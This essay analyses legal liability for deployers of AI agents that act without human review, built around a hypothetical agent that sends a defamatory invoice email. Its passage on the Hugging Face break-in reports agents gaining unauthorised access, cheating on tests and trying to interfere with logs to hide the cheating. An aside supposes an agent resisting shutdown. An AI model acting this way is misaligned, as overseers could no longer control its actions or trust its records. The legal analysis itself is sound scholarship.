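# Deployers as gatekeepers for AI agents that act without human review

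## Gatekeeper liability and the human publication step

Gatekeeper liability is legal responsibility for failing to prevent someone else's wrong. It falls on a party, the gatekeeper, whose cooperation the wrongdoer needs and who could therefore block the wrong by refusing. The usual examples, from finance, are the auditor, who checks a company's accounts, and the underwriter, the bank that brings a company's new shares to investors. A company that lies about its profits has trouble getting the lie to investors without their help.

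AI agents raise the question of who else might act as gatekeepers. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act on outside systems over many steps, such as by sending emails, posting content, submitting forms and spending money. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it instructions and access, and may also be the developer. The deployer seems an obvious gatekeeper because an agent does nothing until somebody deploys it, but it is harder to say how much a deployer can block when no person reads the agent's output before it goes out.

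### One email, sent twice

Suppose a customer owes a small roofing company £4,000, and the office manager asks an AI assistant to write a reminder. The customer had complained about one of the roofers. The assistant, which has access to the staff files, confuses him with another man of the same surname and adds a line to the draft saying the company has since sacked him for theft. In fact, he left for a better job. A false statement like this can lead to a defamation suit once it reaches a third party.

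The manager reads the draft, remembers the man, deletes the line and presses send. Others could also have kept the line from the customer. Before she typed her request, the developer could have trained a model that mixes up records less often, and the company could have denied the assistant access to the staff files. Once the draft is on her screen, she can stop it by doing nothing. If she had missed the line, the company's mail provider could in principle have refused to deliver the message, but mail filters screen for spam and malware and have no information about why a roofer left his job.

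The publication step is the point at which a person sees what an AI system has produced and decides whether to release it. In this case, it lasted perhaps half a minute.

Now suppose the company replaces the assistant with an agent that has access to the mailbox and a standing instruction to chase overdue invoices. One night the agent finds the same invoice, reads the complaint, opens the staff files, makes the same mistake and sends the email. It writes to thirty other customers in the same hour. The developer and the company had the same chances to prevent the mistake beforehand as they had with the assistant, and the mail provider has the same poor chance of stopping the email afterwards. But nobody reviews the email before the agent sends it. The company can still stop it at that point, but only with a control it set up earlier, such as a rule that holds outgoing mail until morning.

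The default has also changed. The assistant's draft would have stayed unsent if the manager had done nothing, whereas the agent's email goes out unless something intervenes. This matters a good deal for a theory about refusing to cooperate, because the manager could refuse without any planning or effort.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might have prevented but neither carried out nor chiefly profited from. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers, whom legislators at the time proposed to punish for hiring undocumented immigrants. In most such settings, the law still penalizes the wrongdoer directly, and liability for third parties supplements this by giving them a reason to police others' misconduct. Kraakman used the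 term "gatekeeper liability" for one form of third-party liability, which applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

Auditors are gatekeepers who can withhold approval. A publicly traded American company must get a certified accountant to sign off on its annual report before releasing it (Van Loo 2020, *The New Gatekeepers*). *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) describes gatekeepers as working with a company to correct false reporting before it happens. The company wants the accountant's signature, so the threat of refusal is enough to make it change the accounts.

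Gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they can prevent, and Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, treats this as their distinguishing feature. It helps explain why anyone would hold them liable. A manager who stands to make ten million from a fraud may accept a serious risk of punishment, but an auditor earns a fee whether the accounts are true or false, so a much smaller threat may be enough to make the auditor careful.

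Kraakman's gatekeeper is different from a whistleblower, who discovers wrongdoing and tells the authorities or the public. An auditor who resigns and keeps quiet has acted as a gatekeeper but, on Cunningham's account, is not a whistleblower. One person can have both roles. American securities law also requires auditors to report illegal acts within the client company, and to the securities regulator if the company's response is unsatisfactory. Some summaries of Kraakman are looser and list whistleblowing as one of the jobs a gatekeeper might do. For the roofing company, the distinction is between holding the email back and finding it in the sent folder on Wednesday morning. Finding it then may well be useful, since the company can apologise and correct the record, but the customer will already have read the line.

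Among those who do block, Kraakman distinguished bouncers from chaperones. As Zittrain (2006) explains in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, bouncers refuse to deal with people who fail some simple test. Chaperones have a deep, continuing relationship with the people they watch, and they use it to monitor and influence behaviour in ways that no simple test would capture. An employer who turns away any applicant without papers is a bouncer. An underwriter who spends months with a company, reads successive drafts of its prospectus and argues about the wording is a chaperone.

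In the email case, a rule that the agent may write only to existing customers would be a bouncer. It would be easy to apply and consistent, but it would not have caught the mistake, because the man who received the false line was an existing customer. The manager who read the draft was a chaperone. She caught the mistake because she had worked with the roofer and knew how he had left. A simple test probably would have missed it.

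### The four conditions

Kraakman did not think that everyone who could block a wrong should be liable for letting it through. Zittrain quotes the four conditions that he set for making gatekeeping a legal duty. In slightly plainer words they are:

1. There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. If fines and damages against wrongdoers already do the job, a gatekeeper adds only expense. They may fail when, for example, senior managers lie to the market to save their jobs while their firm slides towards bankruptcy, since people in that position have little left to lose.

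2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak. Auditors have one strong incentive without any help from the law, namely reputation, because nobody values the signature of an auditor who signs anything. Cunningham reviews the American accounting scandals of the late 1990s and early 2000s as evidence that reputation, even with the legal threats then in force, was too little.

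3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them. This asks for power as well as willingness, and it fails if there is a way round. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to have an outside auditor certify its compliance with a privacy settlement. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook, as Van Loo points out, could respond by taking its business to another auditor.

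4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A duty to block is empty if the gatekeeper cannot tell what to block, or can tell only at a price out of proportion to the harm. Liability can even discourage looking. The auditing profession has long resisted any undertaking to search for fraud, and Cunningham suggests a reason: gatekeepers fear that once they show they can do a task, they will become liable for doing it badly.

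Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, since a nervous gatekeeper obstructs honest business too. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) gave most weight to evasion, because the success of gatekeeper liability against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find someone else to deal with. Others have since raised further doubts. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, for example, Tuch (2017) worries that gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongs.

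The office manager's review of the assistant's draft meets the last two conditions fairly well. A company that dislikes its auditor can look for a more obliging one, but the draft could not go out without passing the manager. On reliability (condition 3), she was therefore arguably better placed than the professionals Kraakman wrote about, provided she actually read the draft. Detection (condition 4) took half a minute, because she had only one short email to check and already knew the facts.

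The other two conditions fit this case less clearly. On condition 2, the company has its own reasons to avoid offending customers, but it has much less private incentive to protect the person the false line injures, a former employee with whom it no longer has any dealings. Condition 1 assumes a wrongdoer whom penalties might deter, and software has no money or liberty to lose. The law has not settled whose act the email was. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that no established doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

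When the agent sends the email without the manager, conditions 3 and 4 are harder to meet. Another person or system has to be in place before the agent starts, to detect problems in thirty-one emails instead of one.

### What courts made of unreviewed text

American courts faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1990s, when online services began to carry large amounts of text that their staff had not read. Defamation law already distinguished publishers, such as newspapers, from distributors, such as bookshops. Publishers edit what they put out and bear more responsibility for it than distributors, which pass material along and are generally liable only if they knew or had reason to know that it was defamatory.

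In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court treated CompuServe as a distributor of an allegedly defamatory newsletter that somebody had uploaded to one of its data libraries. It did so partly because it believed CompuServe could not screen uploads in advance. Zittrain says this belief was mistaken, but CompuServe won without a trial. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a message on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had allegedly defamed an investment bank. The court held Prodigy to the standard of a publisher because it advertised itself as a family service and removed objectionable posts.

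On one reading, this fits Kraakman's theory, because a service that already edits can look for defamation at little extra cost. But the two decisions together also gave services a reason to stop editing. The court in *Prodigy* acknowledged that the company might become more passive, depending on whether the extra revenue from screening covered the cost of insuring against failures in that screening. Congress overrode the *Prodigy* decision by statute the following year.

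The parallel with agents is only partial. CompuServe and Prodigy carried their subscribers' words, while the roofing company chose to run its agent and wrote the agent's instructions. But deployers face the same incentive. If the law attaches responsibility only to the human publication step, a deployer can reduce its exposure by removing that step.

### How model output becomes an external action

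A language model on its own produces only text. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares such models to copilots, which produce useful content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act towards a goal on the user's behalf. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early consumer agent. It ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

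The difference lies mostly in an ordinary program that surrounds the model. For the roofing company's agent, that program would work roughly like this:

1. It sends the model the standing instruction, a record of everything that has happened so far, and a list of available tools with a description of each: search the invoices, open a staff file, send an email.
2. The model replies with text. If the text has the form of a tool request, it contains the tool's name and the details the tool needs, which for an email means a recipient, a subject line and a body.
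3. The program carries out the request. To send the email, it logs in to the mail server with the company's password or access key and hands over the message.
4. It adds the result to the record, whether "sent" or an error, and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when it reaches the deployer's limit on steps or spending.

Most passes through the loop affect nobody outside the company, as when the agent searches the company's own invoices or discards a bad draft. An external action is anything an agent does that reaches an outside party or system, such as sending an email, publishing a post, submitting a form or making a payment. Here, the email becomes an external action when the program hands it to the mail server. There is therefore still a gap between the model's request and its execution, at the step the manager used to handle. The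 program usually executes the request within a fraction of a second, but it could instead wait for an hour or until a person approves it.

Whoever builds or configures the agent decides whether it waits for human review. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They set out five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The name "approver" can mislead, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents that adopts this scale, describes an approver as someone the agent involves only when it runs into an obstacle. An approver would not be consulted on the email about the roofer, since the agent met no obstacle in writing it. An observer has no way to get involved.

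It is hard to know how many agents already work without a publication step. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which humans verified 69% of the decisions that agents made in large enterprises. That is a vendor's figure, and humans may have verified some of those decisions only after the agent had acted. If the figure is roughly right, humans still checked most agent decisions in large enterprises, but nearly a third went unchecked.

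It is hard to move the check forward to the moment when the deployer gives the instruction, because even a lawful and clear instruction can leave open nearly everything the agent might do. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. That instruction is lawful and clear, but it doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use or when it should come back for consent. The roofing company's instruction was far more modest, and still nothing in it indicated that the agent would write to a customer about a former employee.

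### Four kinds of deployer

Deployers differ in what they can see of an agent's work and what they can stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records which actions need a user's approval, whether one approval covers all the actions that follow, whether users can watch the agent live or only replay a recording, and whether there is an emergency stop. A deployer with a good recording but no emergency stop can learn what the agent did but can't prevent it, and an emergency stop is of little use if no one is watching.

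| Deployer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A developer running its own agents | Instructions, outputs, tool requests and the inner workings of the model | Any action or whole run; it can also retrain or withdraw the model |
| A business using someone else's model | Its own instructions, the tool requests, and records in its own systems | Access to its systems, single actions or the whole agent; it cannot alter the underlying model |
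| A company hosting agents for consumers | Activity on its service, across many users, but little of the background to any one task | Any session, or a tool for all users at once |
| An individual running an agent on their own machine | Whatever the agent displays or logs, while they are looking | The program and its passwords, while they are there to act |

The roofing company is a business using someone else's model. It controls the mailbox and the staff files, so it could have withheld either one from the agent. It also knows, from its records and its manager's memory, that the roofer never stole anything. It probably has no one who can write software to intercept the agent's emails before they reach the mail server, so it will depend on whatever controls the agent's supplier has built in.

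A host for consumers is in nearly the opposite position. Its engineers can pause every agent on the service within minutes, and because they see many users, they may notice a pattern that no single user could, such as a hundred agents sending near-identical complaints. But the host doesn't know why a roofer in another town changed jobs. To judge whether what its agents write is true, it would have to learn the facts behind each message. Zittrain thought that bulletin board operators would have to do much the same if the law made them gatekeepers for defamation, which he called "no easy task" when writing about text that people had typed by hand.

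A company can be both a developer and a host. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator and also offered the agent to consumers, so it had a developer's control over the model but, like other hosts, knew little about its users' affairs. A start-up that hosts agents on a rented model knows just as little about its users and lacks that control.

Individuals vary most in how closely they supervise an agent. Someone who watches it work through a web form is in a similar position to the office manager with her draft, but someone who starts it and goes to bed has no publication step. If the agent calls a model over the internet, the model's provider also receives each request and can refuse service. If the model runs on the person's own computer, no provider is involved and that person is the only deployer.

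## Whether the deployer is a gatekeeper or the party at fault

Kraakman's theory requires both a wrongdoer and a gatekeeper, and the wrongdoer is hard to identify in the case of the roofing company's overnight email. The agent wrote the false line about the former employee, but nobody can sue it because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

Punishing the agent would not achieve much either. Kolt reviews the usual ways of keeping a human representative honest, such as performance pay, fines, loss of a licence and damage to reputation. These work because people care about money, freedom and what others think of them, and AI agents by default do not. A developer might train an agent to value its own money, but the agent would then have a conflict of interest with its user. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt also points out that AI agents often fail through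 incompetence, whereas the classic worry about human representatives is disloyalty. The threat of a fine would not have helped the roofing company's agent tell apart two men with the same surname.

Whether a deployer is a gatekeeper depends on whether the email was the agent's act or the company's. Kraakman's first condition for gatekeeper liability was serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. If the agent is the wrongdoer, no penalty ever deters it, so the condition no longer separates cases that need a gatekeeper from cases that don't. If the company is the wrongdoer, the condition may well fail, because the former employee can sue a company with premises and a bank account, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to take care. In that case, we don't need a special theory to explain why the company should answer for someone else's wrong.

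### The agent as a tool

The simplest answer is that an agent's act is the act of the company that deployed it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took this position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He argued that when a person uses a tool to do something, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson also objected to companies talking about agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to escape liability for outcomes the companies had caused. He did not want new statutes before seeing whether product liability and consumer protection law are enough.

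The idea that deployers are responsible for what their agents do is older than language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for American states to adopt, and its official comments call an electronic agent "a tool" of the person who employs it. According to the comments, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

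This view is attractive because it leaves a company no excuse. The roofing company chose the agent, gave it access to the mailbox and stood to receive the £4,000. If the company could blame the software for the email, it would have a reason to use software for all its riskier letters.

But the tool in Ferguson's example does what its user told it to do. The roofing company told its agent to chase invoices, and nobody told it to write about a roofer's departure. The drafters of 1999 assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They did foresee software able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such software appeared. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent built on a language model has no finite list of responses. Older software does, even if the list is too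 long to test in full, and an engineer can analyse the program to find an error.

A defender of the tool view can reply that people answer for where a hammer lands, whether or not they aimed it there. That seems right, but it only establishes whose act it was. People are not liable for every accident with a tool they use. For example, a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning has usually not been negligent.

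The tool view is also fairly favorable to developers. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and the agency set the order aside after he became chair. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency concluded that its complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know its users would break the law with it. This suggests that the user of a general-purpose tool is responsible for its output, and that the maker mostly isn't unless it knows, or should know, about the misuse.

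The FTC's formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may be less inconsistent with this than it looks. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents acted outside their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. In the best known of these incidents, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was a deployer as well as a developer.

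Ferguson also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. Those limits would seem to matter little if the agent's act were simply the company's own, so even a regulator who calls the agent a tool apparently cares how the company controlled it.

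### The deployer as employer

Another argument for holding the deployer liable compares the AI agent to an employee. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is liable for inaccuracies in the summaries it hires people to write, and it must honour the contracts that its human representatives sign in its name. If companies could avoid this liability by using software, Schneier argues, they would have an incentive to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors, because the software would be cheaper and they would not be liable for its mistakes.

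This comparison rests on vicarious liability, which is responsibility for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them. Its best-known form, respondeat superior, makes an employer liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents that act for designers or users. If a clerk puts a libel in a payment reminder, the employer would probably have to pay, because the clerk was still doing the job, however badly. If the agent is comparable to the clerk, its email is an easy case for holding the deployer liable.

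The wider law of agency, which covers anyone who acts on another's behalf with their consent, is less clear-cut, and much of it depends on what the agent had authority to do. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. for delivery 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The boss never approved the price, but the assistant probably had implied authority, because given the hurry and the lack of instructions, the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would accept it.

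The same test is awkward to apply to the roofing company's agent. A sensible clerk would probably not have believed that the company wanted a customer to learn why a roofer had left, so telling the customer might fall outside the agent's authority. Asking what software could reasonably have believed is also strange.

Kolt draws on two rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. The first makes a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) liable for a tort that is within the agent's actual authority or that the principal later ratifies. The second makes the principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Kolt thinks a comparable rule could apply to those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The second rule covers the roofing company's decision to open the staff files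 to an agent that only needed the invoices, and applying it doesn't require deciding what the agent believed. But the harm must have been foreseeable, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably.

Taken literally, agency law could also discourage oversight. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that, because a principal's liability depends on how much control it exercises, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. The *Prodigy* decision gave online services a similar incentive to stop editing. A deployer that set no limits on its agent and did not monitor it would have the best argument that the agent was acting on its own behalf.

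Desai and Riedl have a more basic objection. In law, agency is a relationship between two parties who both consent to it, and the agent owes duties of loyalty and care that a court can enforce. Software cannot consent or owe duties. They worry that if lawyers keep describing software as though it could, the law may grant it legal personality, with rights and a liability shield for the people behind it. They would use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms to avoid, and rely largely on software engineering to prevent them.

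This is less of a disagreement with Schneier than it seems. Schneier is concerned with who should pay, and a legislature could make deployers pay as employers do without giving the software any legal status. The danger Desai and Riedl describe arises if a company can argue that its agent is enough of a person to take the blame.

### One gatekeeper among several

The third view starts from the fact that the roofing company did not make the model, cannot retrain it, and has probably never seen the results of the developer's safety tests. If the model tends to confuse people who share a surname, it will do so for thousands of other businesses, and only the developer can fix this for all of them.

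Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem, a term from earlier writing on computing. Several companies contribute to an agent's conduct, and each can blame the others or the agent. Kolt proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. A court would look at what a party knew about the agent, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and what money and expertise it had. The first criterion is close to Kraakman's question about who can block a wrong. By Kolt's test, both the company and the developer bear some responsibility. The company knew why the roofer had left and controlled the staff files, while the developer controlled the model and very likely has more money.

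The gatekeeper view fits best when there is also a human wrongdoer. Desai and Riedl imagine someone hostile to the US government who instructs an agent to write 200,000 false social media posts about two politicians and make the posts appear to come from many people. That person is a wrongdoer in the ordinary sense and may be abroad, beyond the reach of any penalty. A company that hosts the agent can withhold its service, so it has roughly the same role as Kraakman's underwriter.

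In other cases, the agent's own behaviour looks more like a wrongdoer's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony about the break-in from Chris Painter, the president of METR. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by attempting to interfere with logs.

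Kraakman gave most weight to evasion. Agents that tamper with logs are evading a control, whatever their legal status, much as a client does by hiding documents from an auditor. So gatekeeper theory may be useful for judging which controls will work, even where it does not explain well who is to blame.

Calling the deployer a gatekeeper understates its blame, at least in the roofing case. Like an ordinary gatekeeper, the company gained nothing from the false line in the email, but it did gain from the activity that produced it. The company also started the agent, whereas an auditor doesn't create its client, and without the agent there would have been no email to stop. The label suits developers, hosts and mail providers better than a business that sets an agent to work on its own affairs.

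### Statements a company displays

Courts have so far dealt mostly with chatbots and search summaries, which display text to someone who asks for it. The usual starting point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. The airline then refused the discount.

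Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In a passage that Low (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal described the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website, which is close to the tool view. The tribunal then considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found it had not and awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

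The decision is a weak basis for a law of AI agents. When it came out, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned fellow academics that it was a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis. It also depended on a finding, listed by the law firm Lerners, that Moffatt relied on what the chatbot had written. The email's line about a man being sacked for theft injures him even though he never received the email and relied on nothing.

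A German case comes closer to his position. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the summaries had wrongly said that a publishing house ran subscription scams and operated under changing names. The headnotes to the published judgment, LG München I (2026), describe the overviews as Google's own content and Google as directly liable for them. Google therefore could not use the protections that EU law gives to search engines and to hosts of other people's material.

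According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overviews use their own words and include claims that appear in none of the sources. The court also thought that treating them like search results would leave victims of machine-made falsehoods with no legal remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves.

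CompuServe could argue that it was carrying someone else's words. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company has no such defence for generated text, because there is no other author to point to. The roofing company would have the same problem. However, Google built the system, ran it and displayed the results, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

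The ruling may also not last, because Google has announced that it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision on AI answers in which the court took a different approach. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the debate as still emerging.

Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of Google's AI overviews and multiplies this by more than five trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure must be too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview. But even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second, far more than any staff could check. Most of these errors will be harmless, but some will cause harm. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

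### Contracts and other actions

American law settled the matter for contracts before AI agents existed. In the version of Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

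The Act thus deals directly with the missing publication step. It defines an automated transaction as one in which, in the ordinary course, no individual reviews the acts or records of at least one side. The drafters gave the example of an online bookshop whose machine takes and confirms an order without staff seeing it. They wanted such a sale to bind the shop because otherwise nobody could safely buy from it.

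Suppose the roofing company, under American law, lets its agent buy materials, and the agent orders 400 pallets of slate for a job that needs 40. Section 14 stops the company from arguing that there was no contract merely because nobody reviewed the order, but the company may still have other arguments. The terms depend on the ordinary law that applies to the contract, as the third rule in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*, the Colorado version, provides. The drafters also left most questions of mistake, and of whether a record is attributable to a particular person, to law outside the Act. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so it does not help the former employee.

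Some deployers accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who used AI tools for customer service and honoured the wrong prices they quoted. A business that wants people to buy from its agents has a commercial reason to do this, but no such reason to compensate strangers whom its agents injure.

California has a broader rule that covers both displayed statements and actions. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) in October 2025. Under the bill, any civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal attributed this argument to Air Canada.

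Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. The statute creates no new grounds for suing. A plaintiff must still prove a wrong under existing law, which in a negligence case means a lack of ordinary care. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify these points.

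Under those exceptions, if the roofing company were in California, it could not argue that the agent did it, but it could make the similar argument that nobody would have foreseen a payment reminder about a roofer's dismissal. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that many scholars believe the opacity and unpredictability of AI models upset ordinary ideas of causation. AB 316 does not prevent a defendant from using that unpredictability as evidence. A court might answer that a company that gives an agent access to its staff files should expect their contents to appear in emails, and that seems the better argument on these facts.

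The company and the developer could also blame each other. AB 316 covers both and does not specify which is to blame, so it is compatible with all three views of the deployer.

### The intent gap

None of the claims so far requires proof that anyone meant harm. Other laws do require that, or something close to it, and under those laws it is possible that neither the agent nor its deployer is liable for what the agent does. Suppose the roofing company's agent, still chasing invoices, gets into a customer's payment system by guessing the password. A clerk who did that on purpose could be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law. But the Act requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer, and the agent is not a person, while the manager was asleep and did not intend the access.

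The incidents of July 2026 made this a practical question. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In Anthropic's case, three organisations were affected. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could be liable under the hacking law for what an autonomous agent does. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a rogue agent may have no malicious intent and may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. A person who knowingly broke in the same way would be committing a crime.

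Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that autonomous systems create difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Ohm has urged Congress to consider strict liability for the gravest harms.

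According to the law firm Jones Walker, two scholars, Gervais and Nay, argue that the gap disappears once lawyers understand intent "functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts can't see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct. They also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. If a court can find that a bank intended something, it could perhaps do the same for a company that runs an agent.

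The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, because when a court attributes intent to a bank, a banker normally had that intent. No person intended for the software to guess the password, so the court would have to infer intent from the software's conduct and assign it to the company. A court could do this in a civil case, where the result is payment for damage. It is harder to defend in a criminal case, because it would convict people of something none of them meant to do.

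The gap is also smaller than Weil's remark alone might suggest. Ohm testified that negligence and product liability claims may still be available, along with federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. The customer whose system the agent entered could therefore sue the roofing company for careless supervision. If nobody intended the act and everybody took reasonable care, that claim would probably fail and the customer would bear the loss. The gap matters less for defamation, because a private person suing over a false statement generally does not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm.

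A lawsuit may soon test part of this. On 29 September 2026 an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law over the Hugging Face break-in. The group is seeking an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" but accepts, Liu reports, that the breach was a serious incident.

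### What turns on the label

A principal is liable for an act because the act is its own, whereas a gatekeeper is liable because it could have stopped someone else's. On the actual facts of the roofing case, the company might well lose on either ground, because it had no control on outgoing mail and the staff files were open.

Suppose the company had bought every safeguard that a firm of its size could reasonably afford, and the email had still gone out. As a principal, liable the way an employer is, it would still owe the former employee the same amount. As a gatekeeper, it could argue that it had done what it could, and that no product on the market could have checked why he left. If that argument succeeded, he would have to seek compensation from the developer, whose model made the mistake, or go without.

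Whether a deployer is treated as a gatekeeper or a principal also affects its incentive to give up control. A gatekeeper can benefit from having less power to stop an act, unless the court asks what power it should have kept. Giving up that power doesn't help a principal, because an email the agent sends is still treated as the principal's own.

In negligence, "gatekeeper" and "party at fault" mean nearly the same thing. The *Restatement* rule on careless supervision and the tribunal's finding against Air Canada both hold the deployer responsible for its own conduct and judge that conduct by the precautions it could have taken. A court that took this approach to the roofing company would ask what would have happened if the company had held the thirty-one emails until the office manager came in the next morning.

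## Human approval, delay and undo

The most direct fix for the roofing company is to have the office manager review emails again before they are sent. The agent would still search the invoices and write the reminders, but the program running it would pause before sending and ask her to confirm, which is called an approval prompt. If she is asleep, the program could hold the email until she wakes. If the email has already gone out, the company can try to undo the damage.

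### Inside an approval prompt

The program that runs the agent decides when to ask the user for approval. The software behind Muse, a consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026, first looks for a permission the user has already given. It notifies the user only if none fits, SiliconANGLE reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could originally read files freely but by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started with an automated check in place of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Under Claude Code's original rule, the roofing company's agent could open the wrong man's staff file without asking, and the manager would get her first prompt when the email was ready.

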